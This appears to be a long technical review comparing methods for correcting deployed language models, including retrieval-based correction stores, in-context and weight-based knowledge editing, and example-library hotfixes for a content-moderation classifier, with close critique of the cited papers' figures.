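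1. **Extract the fact.** A language model decides whether the feedback contains a reusable correction and, if so, writes it as a standalone statement. The password fix names the version and both roles, so it makes sense without the original conversation. In a sample of 5,000 feedback events, the model accepted 42.3% of those from the chat assistant and 21.5% of those from the ticket assistant.
2. **Add likely questions.** A model writes five short texts to store with the fact. The first paraphrases the user's original question. The others cover related wordings, such as "Which role is required to reset passwords in v8.2?"
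3. **Test it.** The system adds the fix to the customer's documents and runs the assistant on the original question and three to five new paraphrases. The stored text doesn't contain these paraphrases, so they test wordings that the fix has not simply copied. A query passes if the assistant both retrieves the fix and cites it.
4. **Inspect the failures.** The query "user reset isn't working for my team lead" failed because a general article on resetting one's own password ranked above the fix. The article was a better match for words such as "reset" and "isn't working".
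5. **Rewrite and retest.** A model receives the failed query, the competing documents, the assistant's answer and the current fix, then revises the title, statement and questions. In the example, it added the phrase "another user's", the symptom "greyed out" and a contrast between the two kinds of reset. The new version passed every test.

The loop runs at most three times. In the main evaluation, 56% of the fixes passed in the first round, 32% in the second and 12% in the third.

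The instructions forbid the rewriting model from adding facts that aren't in the correction or the supplied context, but the password example suggests that this is hard to enforce. In the revised statement, the reset action is hidden from analysts, while in one of the new questions it is greyed out. These conflicting descriptions are both absent from the user's comment. The paper's example simplifies a real case, so the real fix may not have had this fault. Still, whoever approves a fix should read the final version, including the added questions.

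### How much the rewriting gained

Hazoom and colleagues tested 100 fixes from seven customers on queries that had not been used to write the fixes. The queries included 110 real questions from past traffic and 300 paraphrases by GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the assistant retrieved or cited the right fix.

| Stored text | Real queries: retrieved | Real queries: cited | Machine paraphrases: retrieved | Machine paraphrases: cited |
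|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | 52.3 | 41.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| With a paraphrase of the original question | 67.0 | 50.7 | 76.1 | 68.5 |
| With five generated questions | 67.8 | 52.0 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| With the paraphrase and four generated questions | 72.9 | 58.9 | 89.4 | 81.5 |
| INO | 77.3 | 68.1 | 93.7 | 86.1 |

INO raised retrieval on real queries by 25.0 points, but 20.6 of those came from storing the five questions. Testing and rewriting added the other 4.4 points, or about five queries. This loop contributed more to citation, adding 9.2 of the 26.8 points. It costs about 31 cents and takes about two minutes per fix, while using the questions alone costs roughly one cent and takes roughly 13 seconds. The loop is still cheap for a company with a few hundred corrections. A team that can't run it would get most of the improvement in retrieval by storing the questions.

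The loop made a bigger difference for support tickets, which are long and often cover several issues. The ticket assistant retrieved the bare correction 35.1% of the time, the version with five questions 63.3%, and the INO version 78.2%. The paper describes held-out queries only for the chat assistant, so the ticket results may have been measured on the same tickets that prompted the corrections.

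Hazoom and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the chat assistant's answers addressed the user's correction. The share that did rose from 52.2% with the bare correction to 73.4% with INO. Over the same comparison, they report that the share of queries for which the assistant didn't retrieve the fix fell from 40% to 13%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the retrieval rates shows how often the assistant followed a fix it had found:

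bare correction: 0.522 / 0.60 = 0.87
INO: 0.734 / 0.87 = 0.84

The assistant followed the fixes about as often as before, so better retrieval explains essentially the whole gain. The slight drop in how often it followed them could be due to harder queries among those newly found, or to chance.

This calculation depends on what the 40% and 13% measure. The paper calls them "misses", a label its judge was told to use both when the assistant didn't retrieve the fix and when it had the fix but didn't address the correction. The retrieval results across all 410 held-out queries imply that the assistant failed to retrieve the fix for about 39% of queries with the bare correction and 11% with INO, so nearly all the misses seem to be retrieval failures. The match is only approximate because the judge probably scored a smaller sample, since the reported p-value of about 0.003 is too large for a difference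 of 21 points over 410 queries.

The paper also reports that when the assistant found the fix, it used it faithfully 81% of the time with INO and 54.1% with the bare correction. This is hard to reconcile with the results above. The assistant retrieved the bare correction 60% of the time, and 54.1% of that is only about 32% of all answers, yet 52.2% of answers addressed the correction. The numbers fit better if 81% and 54.1% are shares of all answers, which would mean the assistant used a retrieved fix faithfully about 93% of the time with INO and 90% without it.

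On real queries, the assistant cited 79% of the bare corrections it retrieved and 88% of the INO versions, which suggests some improvement beyond retrieval. Retrieval still accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain.

The judge also checked whether each new answer kept the correct content of the original. It found major losses in 15.6% of answers with the bare correction and 11.6% with INO, so a new answer can evidently include the correction and still lose something else that was right.

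### Why machine-written paraphrases flatter a method

INO's retrieval rate was 16.4 points higher on GPT-5.4's paraphrases than on real queries. This may be because machine-written questions in the store match other machine-written questions especially well, even though Hazoom and colleagues used different models to write the two sets. Storing five generated questions raised retrieval by 22.3 points on the machine paraphrases but only 15.5 on the real queries. Storing a paraphrase of the user's original question helped more on the real queries, raising retrieval by 14.7 points compared with 12.0 on the machine paraphrases.

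A model that writes test queries also has information that users lack. GPT-5.4 received vocabulary from each customer's documents, which makes its questions sound realistic but also more like the text the system searches. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) examines this problem by tracing which concepts in a simulated query come from the answer side. In the password case, a model given the answer might ask about the Workspace Owner role, which a user whose reset button doesn't work may never have heard of.

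Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found a larger gap when they tested a university chatbot. They compared 1,851 questions generated by Google's Gemini Notebook from the faculty's documents with 322 questions from a survey of students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A generated question might be what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?" The right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the retrieval set-up, but for only 53% to 55% of the students'.

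The second range covers only the 165 student questions that a page in the collection could answer. Students' questions were also concentrated on so few pages that returning the five most popular pages to everyone would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best retriever. The survey may have exaggerated the gap, since people filling in a form probably write shorter questions than people who want an answer.

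Machine-written queries are more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how well any of them will work. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), a report on a shared test of search systems, found that the systems ranked similarly on real and machine-written queries. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, reanalysed the same test and found that systems tended to score higher on the machine-written queries. These queries also favoured systems built on the model that wrote them, though this affected absolute scores more than rankings. In the INO experiment, the five methods ranked in the same order on both sets of queries.

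The order doesn't always hold. Kucia and Gawlik found that a hybrid of word matching and embeddings worked best on machine-generated questions, while embeddings alone did slightly better on students' questions. The gap on the students' questions was only about three queries, which is too small to show that embeddings were better, but the hybrid's advantage had disappeared. The hybrid was also slower, so a team that chose it based on the machine-generated questions would have had slower searches and no better results on the students' questions.

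### What the real queries leave out

The 110 real queries are the best evidence for INO, but they exclude the hardest cases. Hazoom and colleagues collected these queries by searching five months of traffic for questions close to each original one, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.75 that also scored above 0.85 with a second model. This filter would probably reject a question that described the same problem in very different words, which is the kind a fix is most likely to miss. The 77.3% retrieval rate therefore applies to fairly close rewordings, and the rate for all relevant queries is probably lower.

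The filter may have removed many relevant queries. In a separate test, 20 of 1,400 random customer queries (1.4%) retrieved one of the fixes, and a manual check found that all 20 were about the subject of the correction. At that rate, fewer than 8,000 queries would include 110 relevant ones, and seven companies probably sent far more than 8,000 in five months.

The same test is the paper's evidence on spillover. The assistant cited a fix for 12 of the 1,400 queries, and inspection found no wrong retrievals. This is reassuring for ordinary traffic, but zero errors in 1,400 queries is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2%, or 200 wrong retrievals per 100,000 queries. The test also provides little evidence about near misses, which are rare in a random sample. For the password fix, near misses would include "How do I reset my own password?" and a question about who can reset passwords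 in another version of the portal.

INO could make those near misses more likely to trigger the fix. The rewriting model added "Reset other user's password vs reset my own password" to distinguish the fix from the article on resetting one's own password. That contrast may help the assistant interpret the fix after retrieving it, but it also puts the words of the near miss into the searchable text. The loop wouldn't detect this problem because all its test queries should retrieve the fix. An operator could add two or three near misses to each round and rewrite the fix if the assistant cites it for any of them.

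Hazoom and colleagues also tested the fixes in live use, hiding them from a random 20% of users for five days. They compared how much each group's thumbs-up ratings had changed since the same period a week earlier, counting only queries that were likely to retrieve a fix. Relative to the trend among other users, hiding the fixes reduced the tendency to give a thumbs-up by 11.44% (p = 0.055). This just misses the usual 5% standard for significance, so the paper's claim that the experiment "shows" an improvement is a little too strong. Because the test compared having fixes with having none, it provides no evidence that INO's rewriting was better than storing the bare correction.

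The company that built and sells the product produced all these results, using private data that outsiders can't check. The annotators who calibrated the judge also worked there. The large gain from adding questions is still believable, because it appears in both sets of queries and in both assistants. The smaller gain from the loop on real chat queries needs an independent test.

### PatchRAG and the delay before a fix takes effect

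INO's evaluation measures how often a fix works once it is in the store. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also consider how long users wait for it. They define correction lag as the time between the system receiving feedback and consistently giving corrected answers to queries with the same meaning. They also define post-feedback performance, the system's accuracy on those queries after the update, which is much the same as SERAC's edit success.

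In their experiments, Bang and colleagues measured the lag as the time until the updated system was ready for the next query. This is easier to measure than the lag as defined, but more lenient, because a system can be ready within a second of saving a fix and still fail to find it for half of the relevant queries. For INO, the lag would include about two minutes of processing and any wait for a person to approve the fix.

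Bang and colleagues built a simple system, PatchRAG, to test these measures. Each entry in its store contains a question qᵢ, the corrected answer and a passage of supporting evidence cᵢ. The system ranks the entries for a new query q by

score = λ · cos(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) · cos(q, cᵢ), with λ = 0.5.

The first part compares the two users' questions, and the second compares the new query with the evidence. Suppose the team lead's query about a failed reset has a similarity of 0.80 to the question in the password fix and 0.50 to its evidence. An entry about resetting one's own password might score 0.62 and 0.60. A search of the evidence alone would choose the wrong entry, but the combined score ranks the fix higher, at 0.65 against 0.61. PatchRAG then shows the model the best-matching questions and answers with supporting passages, much as CASPER shows its exemplars.

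The researchers compared PatchRAG with RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on questions paired with both relevant and distracting documents. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Averaged over three question-answering benchmarks, PatchRAG's score rose from 52.6 before the feedback to 62.3 after it, while RAFT's rose from 52.5 to 57.3. PatchRAG used the feedback without any training and replied about as fast as RAFT. Cutting RAFT's training to about 5% of the usual steps shortened the delay before feedback took effect, but sharply lowered its accuracy.

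The advantage in lag follows from the design, but the advantage in accuracy is less certain. RAFT made only one pass over the data and trained only a small LoRA add-on, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

The "expert feedback" in these tests was also synthetic. GPT-4 paraphrased every test question and then answered the paraphrase with access to the relevant evidence. The store therefore held a reworded copy of each test question, usually with a good answer. This makes the task much easier than it would be with real complaints, especially for a system that matches questions with questions. Bang and colleagues argue that there was no leakage because the paraphrases differed from the test questions and GPT-4 wrote the answers independently of the official ones. That rules out exact copying, but the results apply only to close paraphrases. The researchers also supplied feedback for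 every test question, including those the system already answered correctly, and didn't test any questions that the feedback shouldn't affect.

Within those limits, the experiments support INO's finding that retrieval matters. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, a standard system scored 28.7. Ranking material with PatchRAG's formula raised the score to 45.6, and adding the stored questions and answers to the model's input raised it to 49.8. With BM25, a standard word-matching method, in place of the embeddings, feedback improved PatchRAG's average by only 1.3 points instead of 9.7. Word matching struggles to find a stored question that shares few words with the new one.

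The researchers also tested worse feedback. The table shows PatchRAG's scores, measured by the percentage of answers that match exactly for the first two benchmarks and by word overlap for HotpotQA.

| Feedback in the store | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for the test questions | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| Answer with the right evidence | 49.8 | 83.9 | 53.2 |
| Answer with automatically retrieved evidence | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
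| As above, but half the answers wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Answer only implied in a long explanation | 34.7 | 77.5 | 39.8 |
| No answer | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |

Automatically retrieved evidence did almost as well as the right evidence, so an operator may not need to find a source passage by hand for the system to use a correction. Stating the answer in the feedback matters much more. On two of the three benchmarks, feedback that omitted or only implied it did worse than no feedback at all. A vague complaint can match a later query as well as a clear one, and then takes up space in the model's input without correcting anything.

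## Whether a corrected fact carries over to its consequences

Every paraphrase of the stored Acme question has the answer "Ruiz", but a question about a consequence usually has a different answer. A fix can therefore work for every paraphrase and still fail for every consequence. The table shows what the model needs to answer several questions once its input includes "Acme's chief executive is now Ruiz".

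| Question | Right answer | What the model needs besides the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Acme? | Ruiz | the meaning of "runs" |
| Which company does Ruiz run? | Acme | the ability to read the fix in reverse |
| Is Hale still Acme's chief executive? | No | the assumption that Acme has only one chief executive |
| Where did Acme's chief executive study? | Ruiz's university | where Ruiz studied |

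If the model never learned where Ruiz studied, the operator would have to store that fact too, or give the model a source that contains it.

### A fact to reason with or an answer to repeat

When the fix is in the prompt, the model processes it together with the question before it starts to answer, so it can connect the name "Ruiz" to whatever its weights hold about Ruiz. If it reasons in writing, it can name Ruiz in one sentence and use the name in the next.

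INLAY's recited answers take effect much later, in the last step of choosing each word, after the model has finished its other processing, so, as Singh explains, no reasoning is left for the answer to influence. If INLAY recited its Acme entry when asked where the chief executive studied, it would say "Ruiz".

Reciting works very well for stored questions. On CounterFact with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, INLAY scored 99.8% on stored questions and 87.1% on paraphrases. Retrieved context scored 85.5% and 46.4%, although Singh tested the two methods on different numbers of edits. Retrieved context did better on questions about consequences.

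### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Fine-tuning also lets the model process the new fact before it answers, so a fine-tuned fact might carry over as well as one in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using facts that no model could have seen before. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or placed them in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers followed from those facts.

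One dataset describes fictional celebrities. A typical training sentence says that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the right name from four, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored close to 100% with the whole dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model's near-zero score, which is worse than guessing, reflects both a failure to reverse the fact and a pattern learned from the training text. The training data also covered a second group of celebrities, and some sentences about them ended with their names. The model always preferred the names it had seen in that position, whatever the description.

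A larger dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. If "gruds" are "abmes" and abmes are "rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting outperformed fine-tuning somewhat on reworded facts and by much more on reversals and on deductions like this one. It had almost no advantage when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

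Putting documents in the prompt had other weaknesses. Lampinen and colleagues included only a random eighth of the documents from their largest datasets, because long prompts caused interference. Performance also fell sharply when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On some tests, including the deductions, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

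Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the facts, then trained on those as well. In many cases, this worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. An operator could apply the same idea to a store of corrections by adding important consequences as separate entries. For example, the fix for Acme could come with a sentence saying where its new chief executive studied.

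These experiments put all the necessary facts in the prompt, whereas the Acme question requires the model to combine one fact from the prompt with one from its weights. The experiments are good evidence that models can reason over text in the prompt, but weaker evidence that a single stored fix will carry over to everything the model learned in training.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on new facts generalised narrowly and depended on how the training text presented them. It calls varied presentation the standard remedy. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for examples drawn from a single task. If the examples fit in the prompt and the model's memory of the prompt keeps them intact, fine-tuning can add at most what the model loses by using that memory imperfectly. A single fix easily fits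 in a prompt, so by this argument fine-tuning would have an advantage only where the model uses the fix badly.

### Teaching a model to use a new fact

Early language models often needed examples of how to use a corrected fact. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, introduced a method called IKE (in-context knowledge editing) that supplies them. Before the actual fix and query, the prompt contains a series of demonstrations, each with another new fact, a question and the answer the model should give. There are three kinds:

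- A copy demonstration repeats the new fact. After "The president of US is Biden", the question "The president of US is?" gets the answer "Biden".
- An update demonstration applies the fact to a paraphrase. If the new fact says that Einstein specialised in maths, then "Which subject did Einstein study?" gets the answer "maths".
- A retain demonstration asks about something else. The new fact says that Messi plays tennis, but "Who produced Google?" still gets the answer "Larry Page".

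IKE picks demonstrations from a training set by cosine similarity to the new fact and puts the most similar one last, next to the query. Zheng and colleagues used 32 demonstrations per query and tested the method on 2,000 changed facts from CounterFact. The table shows their results for GPT-J. The scores for the stored question and its paraphrases are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The score for neighbouring facts is the percentage in which the original answer remained more probable.

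| Method | Stored question | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| ROME (weight editing) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| New fact with 32 demonstrations | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 |

The bare fact was enough for most paraphrases without demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly reduced spillover onto neighbouring facts. This effect was even larger on OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, where the score on those facts rose from 32.3 to 85.1. The scoring is lenient, because a new answer can be more probable than the old one without being what the model would write.

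Later systems keep the design but change how they choose the demonstrations. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the same three kinds of demonstration. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) gives two cases in which IKE failed on a paraphrase and a system with better-chosen retain demonstrations succeeded. In one, IKE's retain demonstrations were about languages, although the edited fact was about a location. Two selected cases don't show how often this matters, but they suggest that retain demonstrations should resemble the fix.

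None of the three kinds of demonstration shows a consequence of the new fact. An update demonstration rewords the question, but the answer is still the one stated in the new fact. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE, tested with Llama-2-7B on the question-answering dataset ZsRE, scored 99.2% on rephrasings but 70.8% on portability, which measures whether the model can apply an edited fact. Portability tests often combine inferences from the fact with reversals and questions that use another name for the subject, so the score on inferences alone may be lower.

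### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which chain facts together. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Versions of GPT-J with edited weights could usually recall the new facts, but they answered only about 8% of the multi-hop questions correctly, down from about 40% before the edits.

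The same work proposed MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and keeps the edited facts in a store. MeLLo has the model split a question into steps and checks each step against the store. For the question about where Acme's chief executive studied, the process would be:

1. The model asks itself who Acme's chief executive is and answers "Hale".
2. The system retrieves the closest stored fact, which names Ruiz. The model notices the contradiction and changes its answer to "Ruiz".
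3. The model asks where Ruiz studied and gives an answer from its own knowledge.
4. The system again retrieves the closest stored fact. It doesn't contradict the answer, so the model keeps it.

Splitting the question into steps makes retrieval easier. The original question may not be very similar to the Acme fix, but "Who is Acme's chief executive?" matches it exactly. However, each question then takes several model calls, and errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, two steps both succeed 81% of the time and three steps all succeed 73% of the time.

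The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Singh's first multi-step version of INLAY required every step to match a stored edit and stopped without an answer if one didn't. It correctly answered only 5.0% of a sample of MQuAKE questions, compared with 22.5% when the system tried to answer each question in one go. The multi-step version failed on facts that nobody had edited, and most of the benchmark's chains mix such facts with edited ones. Of the 354 groups of questions, 277 involved exactly one edit in a chain of two or three steps.

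Singh then let the model use its own knowledge whenever a step had no matching edit, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. All three percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the sample may have been as small as 40 questions. However, Singh reports that the gain also held at two model sizes. In a deployed service, stored fixes would cover an even smaller share of the facts needed to answer users' questions, so this fallback would matter more.

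Even the repaired loop got more than half of the questions wrong. The benchmark also calls for some caution. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that multi-hop editing can advance only with reliable evaluations.

### How far edits spread on RippleEdits

RippleEdits tests two effects of an edit. Propagation is the score on questions whose answers should change as a consequence. Preservation is the score on other questions about the same subject, whose answers should stay the same. If an edit changes Acme's chief executive, a propagation question might ask which university the chief executive attended, and a preservation question might ask where Acme's headquarters are.

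Singh compared several methods on the same 100 edits, checked that each edit had taken effect, and scored the text the models generated. Retrieved context scored highest overall on both models, with 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the two components of the overall score as percentages.

| Method | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: propagation | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
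|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrieved context | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |

AlphaEdit and ROME change the model's weights directly. WISE stores its edits in a separate set of parameters, which it turns on or off depending on the query. On GPT-J, WISE carried edits over to their consequences slightly better than retrieved context did, but it made the model much less accurate on other facts about the same subject. On Qwen, it barely carried them over. The comparison isn't perfectly matched for WISE, because its edits accumulated in the model while the other methods started afresh each time.

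No method got half of the consequences right on either model, and retrieved context, the best method overall, missed about 54% of them. The overall scores give propagation twice the weight of preservation, which helps methods that apply edits broadly, but retrieved context would still lead on both models if the weights were equal.

GPT-J scored only 17.0% on preservation without an edit, when its answers couldn't have changed, so the measure must count correct answers. A low score therefore partly reflects facts the model never knew. Compared with no edit, retrieved context raised preservation on both models, while INLAY cut it by more than half. It isn't clear why the context helped with facts it didn't state, but it may have prompted the models to give short, direct answers that the scoring could recognise.

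INLAY can only repeat stored answers, but a stored answer is probably correct for some of the propagation questions, such as those that refer to the edited subject by another name. This may explain why its propagation score seems high.

GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B are small and old compared with the models companies now deploy. A current model would probably do better with the same context, especially if it reasons before answering. But Singh didn't test one, and a larger model would also have learned more old facts that an edit could contradict.

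### Weight edits against retrieved facts

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison between weight-editing methods and SCR, which retrieves stored facts and selects relevant ones for the model to use as context. The comparison includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Another language model judged whether the generated answers were right. The table shows selected results for the reasoning model on ZsRE, as percentages. The last column in each group is portability.

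| Method | One edit: stored question | One edit: paraphrases | One edit: consequences | Many edits: stored question | Many edits: paraphrases | Many edits: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

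SCR answered paraphrases about as well as the stored questions but answered only half as many questions about consequences correctly. Since it handled the paraphrases, finding the right fact was probably not the main difficulty, although questions about consequences can be harder to match to a stored fact. GRACE did no better than the unedited model on paraphrases or consequences, as expected from its narrow matching radius.

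The weight editors did poorly even on the stored questions. Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could produce the right next word but then return to the old fact in its reasoning. ROME's scores fell to almost zero after many edits. AlphaEdit, which is designed to avoid disturbing existing knowledge, was more stable but had little effect on answers about the consequences of an edited fact. On mathematical problems, ROME lowered the model's accuracy by 2.7 points on average after 10 edits and wiped out nearly all of it after 100, while AlphaEdit reduced it only a little.

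SCR scored 15.5% on unrelated questions, the same as the unedited model. The paper defines this measure as the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, but the unedited model would then score 100%. The figure is more likely the share of correct answers. If so, SCR did not lower overall accuracy on these questions, though it could still have changed some individual answers.

Ren and colleagues explain the damage from weight editing by looking at the activations that pass between a model's layers. These vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The researchers compare the shift an edit causes in each direction k with the usual size of the signal there:

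R_k = |c_k| / s_k

Here c_k is the shift and s_k is the typical size of the signal. A shift of 0.1 is small if the signal is usually about 10, since R is then 0.01, but it is ten times the signal's size if the signal is usually about 0.01. An edit that looks small overall can therefore overwhelm a weak signal, and further edits can add to the damage.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. As edits accumulated with ROME and the related method MEMIT, larger distortions went with lower scores on the stored questions, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant. Distortion and errors could both rise simply because edits accumulate, so the correlations don't establish that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

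SCR slows each answer because retrieval takes time and the retrieved text lengthens the input, while a weight edit adds no delay once it is in place. However, adding a fact to a store is much faster than computing a weight edit, which is an advantage when corrections are urgent.

### Signs that weight edits rely on shortcuts

Weight editors may also score well on a stored fact without having changed what the model treats as true. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editors with very simple changes to the question. One edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from "French" to "English". The researchers then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English".

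The researchers made 2,000 edits per dataset. With Llama-3-8B on a version of CounterFact, the editing methods produced the new answer for 96% to 98% of the original prompts, but also for 67% to 77% of the negated ones, where it was wrong. On ZsRE, they produced it for 83% to 89% of the negated prompts. The researchers also reversed the test by training the edit on "is not English" and prompting with "is", and the models still often answered "English".

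Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits create a shortcut between the subject's name and the target word. The editing methods search for the point in the model where a change most effectively produces the target word, which is often where the model processes the last part of the name. The edit may then link "Darrieux" to "English" in a way that depends little on the words in between. Such a link would produce the right answer to a paraphrase but would help little with a consequence, where the target word is not the answer.

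The claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is overstated. On the fourth, drawn from Wikidata, negation reduced the share of new answers from 65–78% to 4–8%, so the models clearly did respond to "not" there. The paper also reports no results for an unedited model or for a model with the fact in its prompt. Language models can mishandle negation without any edit, so some of the errors on the other datasets may not come from weight editing.

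In a second test, which avoids the problem of negation, the researchers turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After MEMIT edits on the CounterFact data, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but accepted the corresponding statement as true only 37.3% of the time. All nine methods did worse on the true-or-false version for both CounterFact and ZsRE, though a few did better on the other two datasets, mostly where their edits had rarely worked.

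Both tests take little effort to run on retrieved fixes. For Acme, a tester could ask the model whether it is true that Ruiz is the chief executive, and then ask the same about Hale. The second question would catch a model that agrees with every statement.

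## Correcting a content-moderation classifier through its example library

A content-moderation classifier decides whether a service should allow a prompt or a post. Its answer is one of a few labels, so a correction only has to change the label. Unlike in the example of Acme's new chief executive, the model has no further facts to work out. Deciding which other content should get the new label is still difficult, and so is getting the correction to override a label the classifier learned in training.

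Meta's Class-RAG makes such corrections by adding labelled prompts to a retrieval library. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this "semantic hotfixing" and estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a classifier takes days to weeks. They tested the system on prompts for image generators.

### Exemplars from both classes

The library has separate safe and unsafe halves. Each entry holds a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the two nearest entries in each half and shows all four to the classifier as exemplars. The classifier is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as a score.

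Showing the classifier only the correction would be simpler, but it could get many cases right by copying the one label shown. When Murty and colleagues pasted a rule into the input, small models did this. If the four nearest entries were retrieved regardless of label, the classifier could similarly pick the majority label. With two exemplars from each half, each label appears twice, so the classifier has to work out which side the new prompt resembles more.

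The system has no similarity threshold, so the classifier also gets two unsafe exemplars when the library holds none close to the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a garbled prompt about a clock tower came with an unsafe exemplar about an "old fart" with a cane, which the classifier has to disregard as irrelevant. When an operator adds a safe exemplar to unblock a prompt, it displaces only other safe exemplars. If the library already holds unsafe entries close to that prompt, the classifier still gets them alongside the fix.

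Safe and unsafe exemplars can be very similar. One unsafe exemplar reads "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery", and a safe one reads "the surgeon's confident hand maneuvers the scalpel, conducting precise surgery". According to the stored explanations, the first might trigger self-harm and the second is neutral and professional, but it is hard to see a real difference. The explanations don't help, because the researchers gave a larger Llama 3 model each label and asked it for a justification. In another entry, the explanation is only an error message. An operator should read these texts before relying on them.

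The training prompts came from CoPro, a dataset introduced in *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024). A language model wrote prompts about harmful concepts, then rewrote each one to remove the concept. For instance, it changed "A man gets murdered" to "a man gets kissed". Chen and colleagues retrieved four exemplars for each of 61,128 CoPro prompts and trained the classifier to give the label first, then cite the exemplars it relied on, then explain. When deployed, the classifier stops after the label, which keeps it fast.

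Adding a library to a classifier without such training could be risky. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety-screening models on harmful queries with harmless Wikipedia passages added. On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the judgments, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. The study used passages rather than labelled exemplars, so the result is only a reason to test an off-the-shelf classifier with retrieved text before depending on it.

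### Updating the library without retraining

Chen and colleagues measure performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are really unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier blocks. Lowering the cut-off for blocking raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall:

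AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall), from recall 0 to recall 1

Suppose a classifier ranks five prompts by score, and the two unsafe ones come first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first unsafe prompt and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is about (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of prompts that are unsafe, so the same AUPRC can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

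Class-RAG scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts, as did a Llama 3 classifier that the researchers fine-tuned without exemplars. The library helped slightly when they altered the text of the prompts. Averaged over the original prompts and eight kinds of alteration, such as typing errors and extra punctuation, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the classifier without exemplars 0.908.

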